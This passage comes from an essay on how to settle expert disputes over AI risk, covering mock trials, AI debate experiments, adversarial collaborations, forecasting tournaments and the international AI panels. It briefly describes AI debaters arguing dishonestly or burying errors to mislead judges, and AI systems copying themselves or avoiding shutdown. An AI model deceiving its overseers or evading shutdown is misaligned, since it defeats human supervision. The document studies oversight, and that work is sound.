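Another of Thibaut and Walker's experiments favoured the adversarial procedure. The researchers first gave some volunteers a bias by reading them a series of similar cases, most of which involved unlawful behaviour. The volunteers then heard 50 statements about a new case, 25 suggesting that the defendant had acted lawfully and 25 suggesting the opposite. Some heard all 50 from one person, and the rest heard each side's statements from a different person. The earlier cases influenced the volunteers' judgements less when two opposed people presented the evidence. Diamond and Zeisel suggest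 that listeners discount what an advocate says and are less critical of somebody who seems balanced.

### Who asks the questions

Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and two colleagues published an experiment in 2000 in which one party was hiding a damaging fact. In some hearings the judge asked the questions, and in others the parties questioned each other. The judge's questions exposed the fact more often when only the party hiding it knew anything about it. When the opponent had some hint of it, questioning by the opponent worked better.

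This makes sense because a cross-examiner needs some idea of what to ask. A critic who has heard from a former employee that a safety test went wrong can press the company about that test. Without a clue like that, the critic has to guess what to ask, and an investigator who can demand every record would probably do better. As long as AI companies keep most of their evidence to themselves, the experiment supports investigating first and holding the adversarial hearing afterwards.

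Sometimes neither kind of questioning exposes the fact. Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, treat this as a separate problem because Shin's theory implies that judges in the two systems will react differently when nothing is revealed. They should react differently partly because, as the worked example shows, finding nothing is stronger evidence after a thorough search than after a poor one, and a judge who did the searching knows how thorough it was.

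### Feeling heard and getting it right

Thibaut and Walker also asked people which procedure seemed fairer. In one experiment, volunteers stood accused of business espionage in a simulated dispute. Some believed they were guilty, some believed they were innocent, and some didn't know. Both the accused and the observers preferred the adversarial trial. So did students in the United States, England, France and Germany, even though French and German courts rely much more on questioning by judges.

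Part of the appeal was having a lawyer on one's side. Diamond and Zeisel report that participants were more satisfied when there were two lawyers instead of one, when the lawyer represented them rather than the judge, and when they could choose the lawyer. Each feature raised satisfaction by about the same amount. Only the number of lawyers affected observers' satisfaction.

Later researchers tried to separate the effect of the procedure from the effect of winning. In *Procedure and Outcome Effects on Reactions to Adjudicated Resolution*, 111 male undergraduates believed they were charged with something they knew they had not done. Some had an adversarial hearing and others had another kind, and the verdict could be guilty or not guilty. Lind (1982), in *Psychology of Courtroom Procedure*, concludes from the research as a whole that parties generally prefer adversarial procedures and consider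 them fairer.

Diamond and Zeisel mainly objected that the experiments exaggerated the difference between the two systems. In continental European courts, lawyers also suggest evidence and may question witnesses after the judge has finished. In some of the experiments, the judge collected all the facts alone, which Diamond and Zeisel call a parody of the continental system. They suspected that the best procedure might lie between the two.

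The legal scholar Sevier tested such a compromise in *Redesigning the Science Court* (2014). Participants recruited online read about a woman who blamed a blood-pressure drug for severe stomach bleeding and sued the manufacturer. Some read that each side would hire its own expert and cross-examine the other's, while others read that the court would appoint one expert, whom neither side could question. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how likely the procedure was to reach the truth and how well it treated the people involved, which Sevier calls its legitimacy.

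In a study of 241 people, participants rated the inquisitorial version higher for accuracy, at 5.14 against 4.40 for the adversarial version. They rated the adversarial version higher for legitimacy, at 4.70 against 4.30. They apparently felt that rival experts gave them a better hearing, but that a neutral expert was more likely to be right.

Sevier then proposed a science court in which the court appoints the expert and both sides may cross-examine. He compared it with three alternatives in a study of 280 people:

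| Procedure | Preference | Perceived accuracy | Perceived legitimacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court appoints the expert, and both sides cross-examine | 6.05 | 5.64 | 5.24 |
| Court appoints the expert, without cross-examination | 5.02 | 5.09 | 3.82 |
| Each side chooses an expert from a pool approved by the court | 4.31 | 4.32 | 4.75 |
| Each side hires any expert it likes | 4.04 | 4.23 | 4.78 |

The top two rows are the most useful to compare because they differ mainly in whether the parties can question the expert. Allowing questions raised the legitimacy score by 1.4 points and the accuracy score by about half a point. Choosing experts from an approved pool made almost no difference as long as the parties still hired them.

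These scores measure what people believed after reading a short description. None of the participants had a case of their own, and nobody checked whether the procedures reached the right answer. Some legitimacy questions were about whether the procedure let people present their arguments, so a version with cross-examination was bound to do well on them. The scores for two of the procedures are nearly identical to those in Sevier's first study, down to how widely the answers varied, so the studies may have shared participants and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

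A hearing can therefore feel fair to both sides and still mislead the judge. The partisan law students gave their clients the loyal representation that people say they want, and hid almost everything that hurt those clients. The research on fairness is encouraging if an official mainly needs both worried and sceptical experts to accept a decision, but it doesn't show that the decision would be correct.

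### Does advocacy reward winning over truth?

Scientists often object to adversarial hearings because an advocate's job is to win. Diamond and Lempert (2018) write in *Science & the Legal System* that scientists ideally share the aim of finding the truth, while litigants try to persuade "regardless of where the truth lies". An advocate can also win by making a good witness look foolish, which may be easier than gathering evidence.

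Hensler (1991), in *Science in the Court*, reports another complaint, that "duelling experts" put good scientists off and leave the courtroom to "hired guns". Diamond and Lempert's survey of distinguished American scientists and engineers gives some reason to doubt this. Of those who responded, 54% said they had been asked to help in a legal case, and most of these had agreed at least once. But an eminent witness can still be selective, and those who responded may have been more interested in the law than those who did not.

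Sevier describes a case in which nobody caught an expert's error in time, although defenders of advocacy argue that the other side will catch such errors. Sally Clark, an English lawyer, stood trial for murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in such a family was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the chance of one such death, 1 in 8,543. That is valid only if the deaths are independent, and a family that has lost one baby may have genes or living conditions that endanger the next. The jury convicted Clark, and she spent more than three years in prison before a court overturned the verdict.

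Neither the defence nor the judges corrected the error in time, although the defence had a strong motive to look for it. An opponent needs the right expertise as well as a motive, so each side in a hearing on AI risk would need someone who can spot a false assumption of independence.

### AI models as advocates

Mock trials rarely show whether opposed advocates help a judge find the truth, because they tend to measure the search for evidence, bias or satisfaction. Experiments with AI models come closer to showing this. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed that two AI systems debate a question in front of a human who knows less than they do. They wanted people to be able to supervise systems too capable to check directly, and they hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. Researchers can test the proposal with questions whose answers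 they know but the judge doesn't.

Early results with human debaters were mixed. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that reading one argument for each of two answers didn't help people answer hard questions about a story. The following year Julian Michael and colleagues let people debate at greater length. The debaters had read a story and could quote from it, but the judges couldn't see it. Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time after a debate, compared with 74% after talking to a single expert, who argued for the wrong answer half of the time.

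In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues repeated this kind of test with AI debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, judges became more accurate, apparently because the extra skill helped the honest debater more than the dishonest one.

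The debaters' quotations probably contributed a lot to this success. The software marked which quotations came from the story, so a debater could leave out an awkward passage but couldn't invent a helpful one. Milgrom and Roberts had likewise assumed that parties could withhold evidence but not fabricate it. Both debaters could also read the whole story, which put them in the top row of the table on silence, or above it.

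In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. Debate beat a single AI adviser that had been told at random which answer to defend. When the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't, debate also beat having the judge answer alone. On the other tasks, where the debaters' only advantage was greater ability, the results of that second comparison were mixed. Debate may therefore help less in disputes over AI danger, where much of the disagreement is about how to interpret evidence that both sides have already read.

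In 2025 Salman Rahman and colleagues had AI models debate factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change for human judges, many of whom already had firm opinions on these subjects. Judges were up to about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after consulting a single AI adviser. Those who began with mainstream views gained the most, while sceptical judges gained less than five points.

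Joshua Engels and colleagues studied what happens when a supervised system is stronger than its supervisor. They measured the difference in strength on the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point gap means the stronger player should score about 91%. At that gap, supervision by debate succeeded only about 52% of the time, and it became less reliable as the systems grew stronger. But each of the three other methods they tried succeeded less than 14% of the time.

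AI debaters also overestimate their chances of winning. In 2025, Pradyumna Shyama Prasad and Minh Nhat Nguyen asked debating models how likely they were to win. Since only one side can win, the two answers should average 50%. Instead, they averaged about 73% at the start and 83% by the last round, even though the models had heard the opposing arguments. Human advocates may do the same, so a judge shouldn't treat an advocate's growing confidence as a sign that the evidence is getting stronger.

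A dishonest debater can also bury an error in a very long argument, a problem Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to say which of a hundred steps is at fault, so the judge has to weigh a detailed argument against a vague objection. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed new rules under which, given certain assumptions, an honest debater can win without far more computing power than the dishonest one. They proved this mathematically for an idealised debate and did not test it with real judges.

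Arguments about AI catastrophe can be just as long, and there is no answer key for scoring the judges. The experiments therefore give the most support to hearings on narrower disputed claims, such as what a company's tests found, where each side can cite a document and the judge can check the quotation. They give much less support to asking a judge to decide, after hearing two eloquent advocates, whether the risk of extinction is 1% or 40%.

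### Two hybrids

Some courts try to avoid relying entirely on partisan experts by letting the judge appoint a neutral one, as in Sevier's design, whom the parties can still cross-examine. American judges have this power but seldom use it. The expert has no client to please, and cross-examination can expose mistakes. But the judge has to find someone both competent and neutral, as was already hard to do for Kantrowitz's panel of judges, and here one person's opinion may decide the case. In a dispute over AI, a court could limit the expert to a task that depends less on opinion, such as repeating a company's safety test and reporting the result.

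Australian courts developed another method, called concurrent evidence or, informally, "hot-tubbing". The opposing experts meet before the hearing and write a joint list of what they agree and disagree about. They then give evidence together. The judge leads a discussion of each disagreement, and the experts can question one another directly as well as answer the lawyers. An expert will find it harder to bluff when questioned by a well-informed colleague than when facing only a lawyer. However, the method favours confident speakers, and it can't uncover documents that neither expert has seen. A judge in an AI case would still need to get the company's records first and give both experts time to read them.

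## Structured disputes between people worried and sceptical about AI

When experts give evidence together in an Australian court, a judge still decides who is right. In an adversarial collaboration, the two sides instead agree on a test to decide who is right.

### How an adversarial collaboration works

An early example, published in 1988, resolved a dispute between two psychologists. Miriam Erez had found that people were more committed to a goal if they had helped to set it, and Gary Latham had found that this made little difference. They designed four experiments together, with their colleague Edwin Locke as a neutral third party. Much of the conflict came from how the experimenters had presented goals to people who had no say in them. Latham's team had explained the reasons for the goal, while Erez's had curtly announced it. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman later developed a similar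 procedure independently and promoted it under its present name.

The organiser first chooses opponents who disagree but are willing to work together. Suppose one expects AI agents to escape human control soon and the other doubts it. Each restates the other's view until the other accepts the summary. They then look for cruxes, which are claims that would change their minds if settled. "AI will become dangerous" is too vague, but "by 2028, an AI agent will copy itself onto another company's computers without permission" might work. They agree on who will decide whether it has happened and what counts as permission. Both also record how likely they think the event is and what they would believe about the larger danger in either case, so that neither can later claim to have expected the result all along. When the answer is known, they give new forecasts.

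In 2009 the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Gregory Mitchell warned that adversarial collaboration works best where people need it least. Researchers with testable theories and respect for one another can easily design a joint experiment, but opponents can hardly begin to do so when they disagree about what counts as evidence and their political allies treat any concession as weakness.

### Two theories of consciousness

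Even a well-run test may not change anyone's mind. Leading supporters of two theories of consciousness agreed in advance on predictions that would count for or against each theory. According to global neuronal workspace theory, people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it to other regions. According to integrated information theory, consciousness depends on how the parts of a system affect one another, and in humans it arises mainly towards the back of the brain. The Cogitate Consortium, a research group, then tested the predictions on 256 people and published the results in Nature in 2025.

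Participants looked at pictures for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds while the researchers recorded their brain activity. The workspace theory predicted a burst of activity at the front of the brain when a picture appeared and another when it vanished, but the second burst was mostly missing. Integrated information theory predicted that areas at the back would stay synchronised for as long as the person saw the picture, but the researchers didn't find that. Both theories also made some correct predictions.

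Neither side gave up its theory. Supporters of each argued that the experiment's limitations could explain the failed prediction. The wider argument became more bitter in 2023. After the researchers announced their first results, more than a hundred academics signed a letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience.

The collaboration was still useful to outsiders, who can now point to a failed prediction for each theory that its own supporters had endorsed. But a theory consists of many assumptions, and its supporters can usually blame a failure on one of the less important ones. People who forecast or dismiss an AI catastrophe also rely on many assumptions.

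### The 2022 tournament and its follow-up

The Forecasting Research Institute tried something similar in 2022, when it held a tournament in which 169 people debated and forecast threats to humanity, including AI. Some were experts on a relevant subject and the rest were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record on short-term questions. The median AI expert put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much. Some critics blamed this on a lack of serious engagement, or on experts not knowing the arguments for AI risk well enough to make them.

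The institute ran a smaller project in April and May 2023 to test these explanations. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the project. The organisers recruited eleven sceptics from the tournament, nine superforecasters and two experts. All had put the chance of extinction below 1% and had impressed the organisers or other participants with their reasoning. The eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to give figures above 10%. To find them, the organisers started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project.

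The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below one million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for a million years.

Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays on why AI might make this the most important century, and most attended question sessions with AI risk experts. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, and both had to summarise the other's view and suggest cruxes. Moderators stepped in when the online discussion became combative.

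The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the median concerned participant's fell from 25% to 20%. Mazur had found that putting questions to opposing experts reduced their disagreement about power lines, but these two groups' final estimates still differed by a factor of more than 150.

Even the small change in estimates owed little to the discussion. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said governments and the public had begun to take the danger more seriously, which they could have learned from the news. GPT-4 had just come out, and politicians were talking about regulation. Only one gave a reason that sounds like it came from debate, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared.

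Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding was the main problem, because by the end each side could summarise the other's best arguments fairly well. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed that the sceptics had left out the first argument on the concerned group's list, which was that many things must go *right* for humanity to survive. This omission may be serious, because the argument concerns which outcome people should expect by default.

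### What the best cruxes could achieve

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. The organisers turned the most promising into precise questions about future events, nearly all with a deadline of 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if that event happened. Rosenberg and colleagues used these estimates to calculate how much the disagreement between each sceptic and each concerned participant should narrow or widen once they learned whether the event had happened. The table gives the figure for the median pair on some of the questions.

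| Event by 2030 | Chance, concerned | Chance, sceptics | Expected change in disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI models can replicate themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 1% | 5.4% smaller |
| An AI system assembles a complicated model car from instructions | 20% | 5% | 2.8% smaller |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 11.5% | 2% | 2.1% smaller |
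| The computing power needed for a leading result falls a hundredfold within a month | 15% | 2% | 1.4% smaller |
| The United States adopts at least four of twelve listed AI policies | 65% | 15% | 7.1% larger |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their own risk estimates | 20% | 3% | 10.3% larger |

The best crux, on METR's findings, would remove about a twentieth of the disagreement. One pair, whom the organisers call Blake and Yael, shows why the figure is so low. Blake, a sceptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2%, and Yael put it at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, widening the gap to about 30 points. If METR didn't find them by the deadline, Blake would stay at about 0.2% and Yael would fall to 19.4%, narrowing the gap to about 19 points.

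Blake gave the discovery a 15% chance and Yael gave it 31.5%, which the organisers combined into 22%. Weighting the two gaps by 22% and 78% gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than before. The organisers measured disagreement on a logarithmic scale, so the percentages in the table differ slightly from this simple average. Blake and Yael would probably end up a little closer, mainly because Yael would become less worried if the discovery wasn't made.

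The typical sceptic would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1%, a stronger reaction than Blake's, but gave the discovery only a 1% chance. No crux could have been much better for such a person. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1% or more, because the average of their possible future estimates would then be above 0.1%.

For each group, the most informative question with a 2030 deadline was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The concerned group would learn a lot if prominent safety researchers halved their estimates of the risk, but the median sceptic would learn nothing from this. The sceptics would learn most from superforecasters changing their minds. An official trying to settle the dispute by citing respected people would therefore need to cite different people to each side.

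Some of these numbers are also unstable. The organisers asked twice about a pair of escalating disasters caused by AI, once as a ten-minute exercise and once as a task of about an hour. The median concerned participant put the chance of a later catastrophe, if those disasters happened, at 37% in the quick exercise and 17% in the longer one. After more thought, participants saw the disasters as a mildly reassuring sign rather than an alarming one, perhaps because a disaster that people survive may persuade governments to act.

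### Near-agreement over a thousand years

At a participant's suggestion, the organisers also asked about a wider set of harms over a longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and a fall in average well-being below 4 on a ten-point scale, in each case because of AI. The median concerned participant gave a 40% chance that at least one would happen within a thousand years, and the median sceptic gave 30%. But they expected the harm at very different times:

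| When the harm happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(These are medians, so the columns don't add up to exactly 100%.)

Both groups thought AI would very probably outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100, with the sceptics giving this a 90% chance and the concerned group 88%. But they disagreed about when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median forecast was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. The sceptics expected a long tail of tasks that still needed people, slow progress in robotics, and companies or governments that chose not to use the most powerful systems.

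So a large part of the dispute is about speed. Sceptics who expect AI to take centuries to become dominant also expect people to have time to notice and fix problems. Another part is about how bad the harm would be. The concerned group's median probability that an AI would intentionally cause human extinction by 2100 was 12% and the sceptics' was 0.02%, about as far apart as ever. The sceptics' argument that a few people would survive almost anything explains only some of this gap, because the medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100 were also far apart, at 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics.

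Nobody has a record of forecasting events centuries away, so the 30% and 40% are better evidence of people's attitudes than of what the year 3000 will be like. They do show that "sceptic" is a misleading label for many of these people. One wrote that a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policies as a 25% chance. An official who heard only the headline figures of 0.12% and 20% would not have learned this.

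### Which forecasts have resolved

Most of the 2023 questions remain open until 2030, including the one about METR. People may dispute even that answer. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked what "avoiding shutdown" meant. It could mean renting servers from several companies, so that a new copy of the model starts whenever somebody switches one off, or it could mean breaking into secure computing centres, which is much harder.

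Another of the 2023 questions was whether AI would be responsible for solving a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2030. The sceptics gave this a 20% chance and the concerned group only 10%. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on the institute's standing panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium problem by 2040.

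Both groups in the 2023 project thought a solution by 2030 unlikely, and said that learning whether one had been found should hardly change their views on catastrophe. If one were found, the median sceptic would put the probability of catastrophe at 0.12% and the median concerned participant at 20%, the same figures they gave at the end of the project.

More of the 2022 tournament's questions have now resolved, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 whose answers were known by mid-2025. AI had progressed faster than either group expected. In July 2025, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The experts had given this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this and three other tests of AI, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability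 of 25%, and the superforecasters 10%.

The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, but they did worse on green technology. The tournament's participants expected clean hydrogen to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to be capturing far more carbon dioxide from the air. The experts were further off than the superforecasters on both. They may have expected technology of every kind to advance quickly, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

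The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between forecasters' short-term accuracy and how worried they were about existential risks. Officials therefore can't yet use recent forecasting records to pick a side, although the questions that resolve in 2030 will provide a longer record.

### The superforecasters have moved

Events may be narrowing disagreements about AI that discussion did not narrow. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of members of the institute's standing panel who took part in both of two surveys, one in the summer of 2025 and the other in April and May 2026. They rated how important AI will be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89,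 so the difference between them halved in nine months.

The panel also forecast when most of its members would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition requires a system on sale that beats 90% of professionals at almost all the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a human. The experts and the superforecasters both gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it does, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. They also forecast when AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The superforecasters said 2028 and the experts said 2030.

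The superforecasters now expect slightly faster AI progress than the experts do, but the two groups may still disagree about catastrophe. These experts are a broader group than the concerned participants of 2023, and the sceptics of 2023 already expected very capable AI this century. However, if the sceptics' low estimates of risk depended on having centuries to adapt, shorter timelines should raise those estimates. Asking the original 22 participants the same questions again would show whether this has happened.

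### "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology"

Two widely read publications from April 2025 set out opposite expectations for AI. In the scenario "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others describe AI systems that automate AI research and soon far surpass humans. In "AI as Normal Technology", the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did.

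At a two-day workshop that July, Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a joint essay, which the others revised until it represented their views. It appeared in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025).

It lists eleven points of agreement. Both sides expected AI to match or beat experts on most existing tests within a few years, but thought it might still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. They agreed that nobody has solved how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and that such systems should not control critical infrastructure. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that a rapid, secret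 improvement in a company's AI would be dangerous.

The remaining disagreement is mostly about "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply. "AI 2027" expects that AI companies will probably get there within about a decade by automating their own research. Kapoor and Narayanan think getting there would need slow feedback from the real world, and expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. They also put considerable trust in controls outside the AI system itself, which "AI 2027" expects to fail against systems much more capable than people.

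The essay would be more useful to a legislator than two more opposing manifestos, because a legislator who wants to require audits can cite both sides without first deciding when strong AGI will arrive. It also shows why shared predictions make poor cruxes. If both sides expect the same things until about 2029, seeing those predictions come true won't show who is right about the 2030s.

Opponents can agree and still be wrong. Kapoor and colleagues all expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. But in 2022, experts and superforecasters both underestimated how fast AI would progress.

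The authors said they would keep working together on ways to tell early which future is coming. Neither side has persuaded the other. In a guide to their essay on the site AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why it is hard to find a middle ground between the two views. The "AI 2027" team reported in its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that its timelines had shortened slightly and that it was somewhat more confident in them.

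### Why the disagreement persists

Lack of time is the most hopeful explanation for the continued disagreement, since organisers could fix it. The concerned participants in 2023 spent only 31 hours on the project, while the sceptics spent 80. But the sceptics' median forecast moved by only 0.02 percentage points, and the two camps in consciousness research had years and still disagreed. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that more intensive projects, in which people meet in person, might do better, but their results give little reason to expect this.

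Different starting points explain more of the disagreement. The sceptics tended to start from the fact that the world usually changes slowly and humanity has survived for a very long time, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Suppose both groups then see evidence that is ten times more likely if AI is heading for catastrophe than if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, a sceptic at 0.12% should move to about 1.2%, and a concerned person at 20% should move to about 71%. Both have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, yet the gap has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. To bring the sceptic up to 20%, the evidence would have to be about 200 times more likely if catastrophe were coming than if it weren't.

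The two groups also placed the burden of proof differently. Many sceptics reasoned that a long list of things must go wrong before everyone dies. If there are five, each with a 30% chance given the ones before it, the risk is about 0.2%. Some concerned participants reasoned that several things must go right for humanity to survive. If there are three, each with a 90% chance given the ones before it, the risk is 27%. These probabilities are invented, and none looks unreasonable alone, but the resulting risks are close to the two groups' real medians. A referee could ask each side to estimate the probabilities on the other's list, which would at least show each side that its answers to the two lists conflict.

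Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary argued about which side had the burden of proof. One pointed out that people who predict something unprecedented have to rely on theory, because history offers them little support. Another replied that long theoretical arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records is a bad sign. He also thought the worried side had more to lose by changing its mind, since its work would no longer be among the most important in history. That incentive is a fair reason to be cautious about the worried side's estimates. But superforecasters earned their records mostly on questions about the next year or two, where assuming little will change usually works, and they then badly underestimated AI progress.

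Finally, the organisers picked only people whose estimates were below 1% and people they expected to be above 10%. The median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5%, so a typical researcher would have qualified for neither team. People with extreme views may be harder to persuade, and 22 participants can't represent a whole field. A collaboration between researchers at 2% and researchers at 10% might find better cruxes, and the answers would matter to more of the people governments are likely to consult.

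## An adversarial hearing compared with a single expert body

Governments that want joint advice on AI have so far appointed single expert bodies instead of holding hearings. The two main international bodies are the one that produces the International AI Safety Report and the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The case for an adversarial procedure depends partly on how these bodies handle disagreement under their rules.

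### The International AI Safety Report

The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in England, asked for the *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (UK government, 2024), and the British government chose the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to chair it. Under the rules set out in the report, the chair decides the scope, picks the writers and has the final say on the wording. The participating countries nominate an Expert Advisory Panel, whose members comment on drafts but don't write them.

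More than 30 people wrote the latest edition (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Outside specialists read early drafts. The advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, and organisations from civil society and industry then read a combined draft. The industry reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The writers used the feedback "where appropriate", and the 2024 rules don't require them to explain why they rejected a comment.

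The rules require that advisory panel members who still disagree with a near-final draft be offered the chance to have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. The UK government wrote this rule for the first report, but its notice *International AI Safety Report* (2024), last updated in July 2025, still describes it. The 2026 edition's table of contents lists no appendix of dissents, so any dissents would have to be in the footnotes.

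The rule also doesn't cover the writers or the other reviewers, who include some of the field's best-known opponents. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology" with Arvind Narayanan, was one of the 2026 writers. The senior advisers included Narayanan, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, the last two of whom have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Readers can see that both camps took part, but not which sentences they argued about.

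### The UN panel

The General Assembly created the UN panel in August 2025. According to the panel's FAQ, more than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the Assembly appointed them in February 2026. No country can have more than two members. Members must disclose conflicts of interest, and the UN doesn't review or approve their findings. In March the members elected Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs.

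The panel's members had about three months to write the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). They met once in person, for three days, and more than 60 times online, and left wider consultation with outside experts for later. The report lists several questions that can't yet be answered from the evidence, including how AI will affect jobs. The members call the text a "broad consensus" and don't expect everyone on the panel to endorse every point.

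Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complain in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (2026) that this smooths over disagreements the panel has a mandate to document. They found no explanation of how the panel treats minority positions or how much agreement it counts as consensus. They aren't hostile to the idea of a panel, since Dignum sat on the UN advisory body that recommended one.

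This gap goes back to the founding resolution. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, governments couldn't agree on detailed rules, so the co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs have to write them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested noting dissenting opinions, and holding a two-thirds vote on the final report if an advisory council couldn't reach consensus.

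The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) shows that a single body can publish more of its disagreements. Bommasani (2025) explains in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* that IPCC authors seek agreement through repeated discussion, without voting. If they fail, they use standard terms tied to ranges of probability and may describe rival interpretations. The IPCC also attaches comments from dissenting authors and reviewers. However, as Tucker and colleagues point out, governments approve its summary for policymakers line by line, and officials are most likely to read that part.

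The two AI bodies also overlap. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other. Two of the UN panel's members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which the UN panel cites. An official who finds the same claim in both reports shouldn't treat them as two independent opinions.

### The American consensus conferences

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) tried something between a committee and a science court. In 1977 its director, Donald Fredrickson, began a series of conferences at which a neutral panel listened to experts and then issued a statement. Jacoby (1993) writes in *Consensus Development at NIH* that Fredrickson used the science court as a model.

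Each conference took 12 to 15 months to plan. A committee of NIH staff and outside experts wrote questions about whether a medical technology was safe and effective. It also chose the speakers and a panel of 10 to 15 people, including researchers, doctors, statisticians and representatives of the public. The panel heard evidence for a day and a half and drafted its statement that afternoon and evening. The next morning it presented the draft to the audience for comment and then held a press conference.

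This gave the conferences something like Kantrowitz's neutral judges, but they had no case managers and no cross-examination. Speakers couldn't challenge one another, and nobody had to make sure that each side had a good advocate. Jacoby says that supporters of treatment dominated a 1984 conference on lowering cholesterol and a 1985 conference on chemotherapy for breast cancer. Some conference chairs were doing research on the topic or had already taken a position on it.

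A panel that has to agree overnight may also limit itself to the easy points. In 1992 one panel endorsed keyhole surgery to remove the gallbladder, calling it largely safe if the surgeon was competent. Many surgeons were just starting to use the technique, but the panel didn't tell patients how to find a competent one.

Jacoby's best example is the 1983 conference on liver transplants. Medicare, the government's health insurance for older people, needed to decide whether to pay for them. The panel received the evidence well in advance, both sides had good speakers, and soon after the panel reported, Medicare agreed to pay. The conference probably worked well because a real decision depended on it and people had prepared. However, Jacoby strongly supported science courts, and he picked the examples.

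NIH ended the programme in 2013, saying that other organisations now did this kind of review. Most of them were single expert bodies that collected and graded all the published studies on a treatment. That method suits medicine, where there may be dozens of trials of a treatment. Much of the dispute over AI danger concerns systems that don't exist yet, so there are far fewer studies to collect.

### How the two approaches compare

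In the table, "strong" means several studies or cases support the same conclusion, "weak" means only a few imperfect ones exist, and "missing" means nobody seems to have made the comparison.

| Criterion | Which approach does better | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Unknown | Missing |
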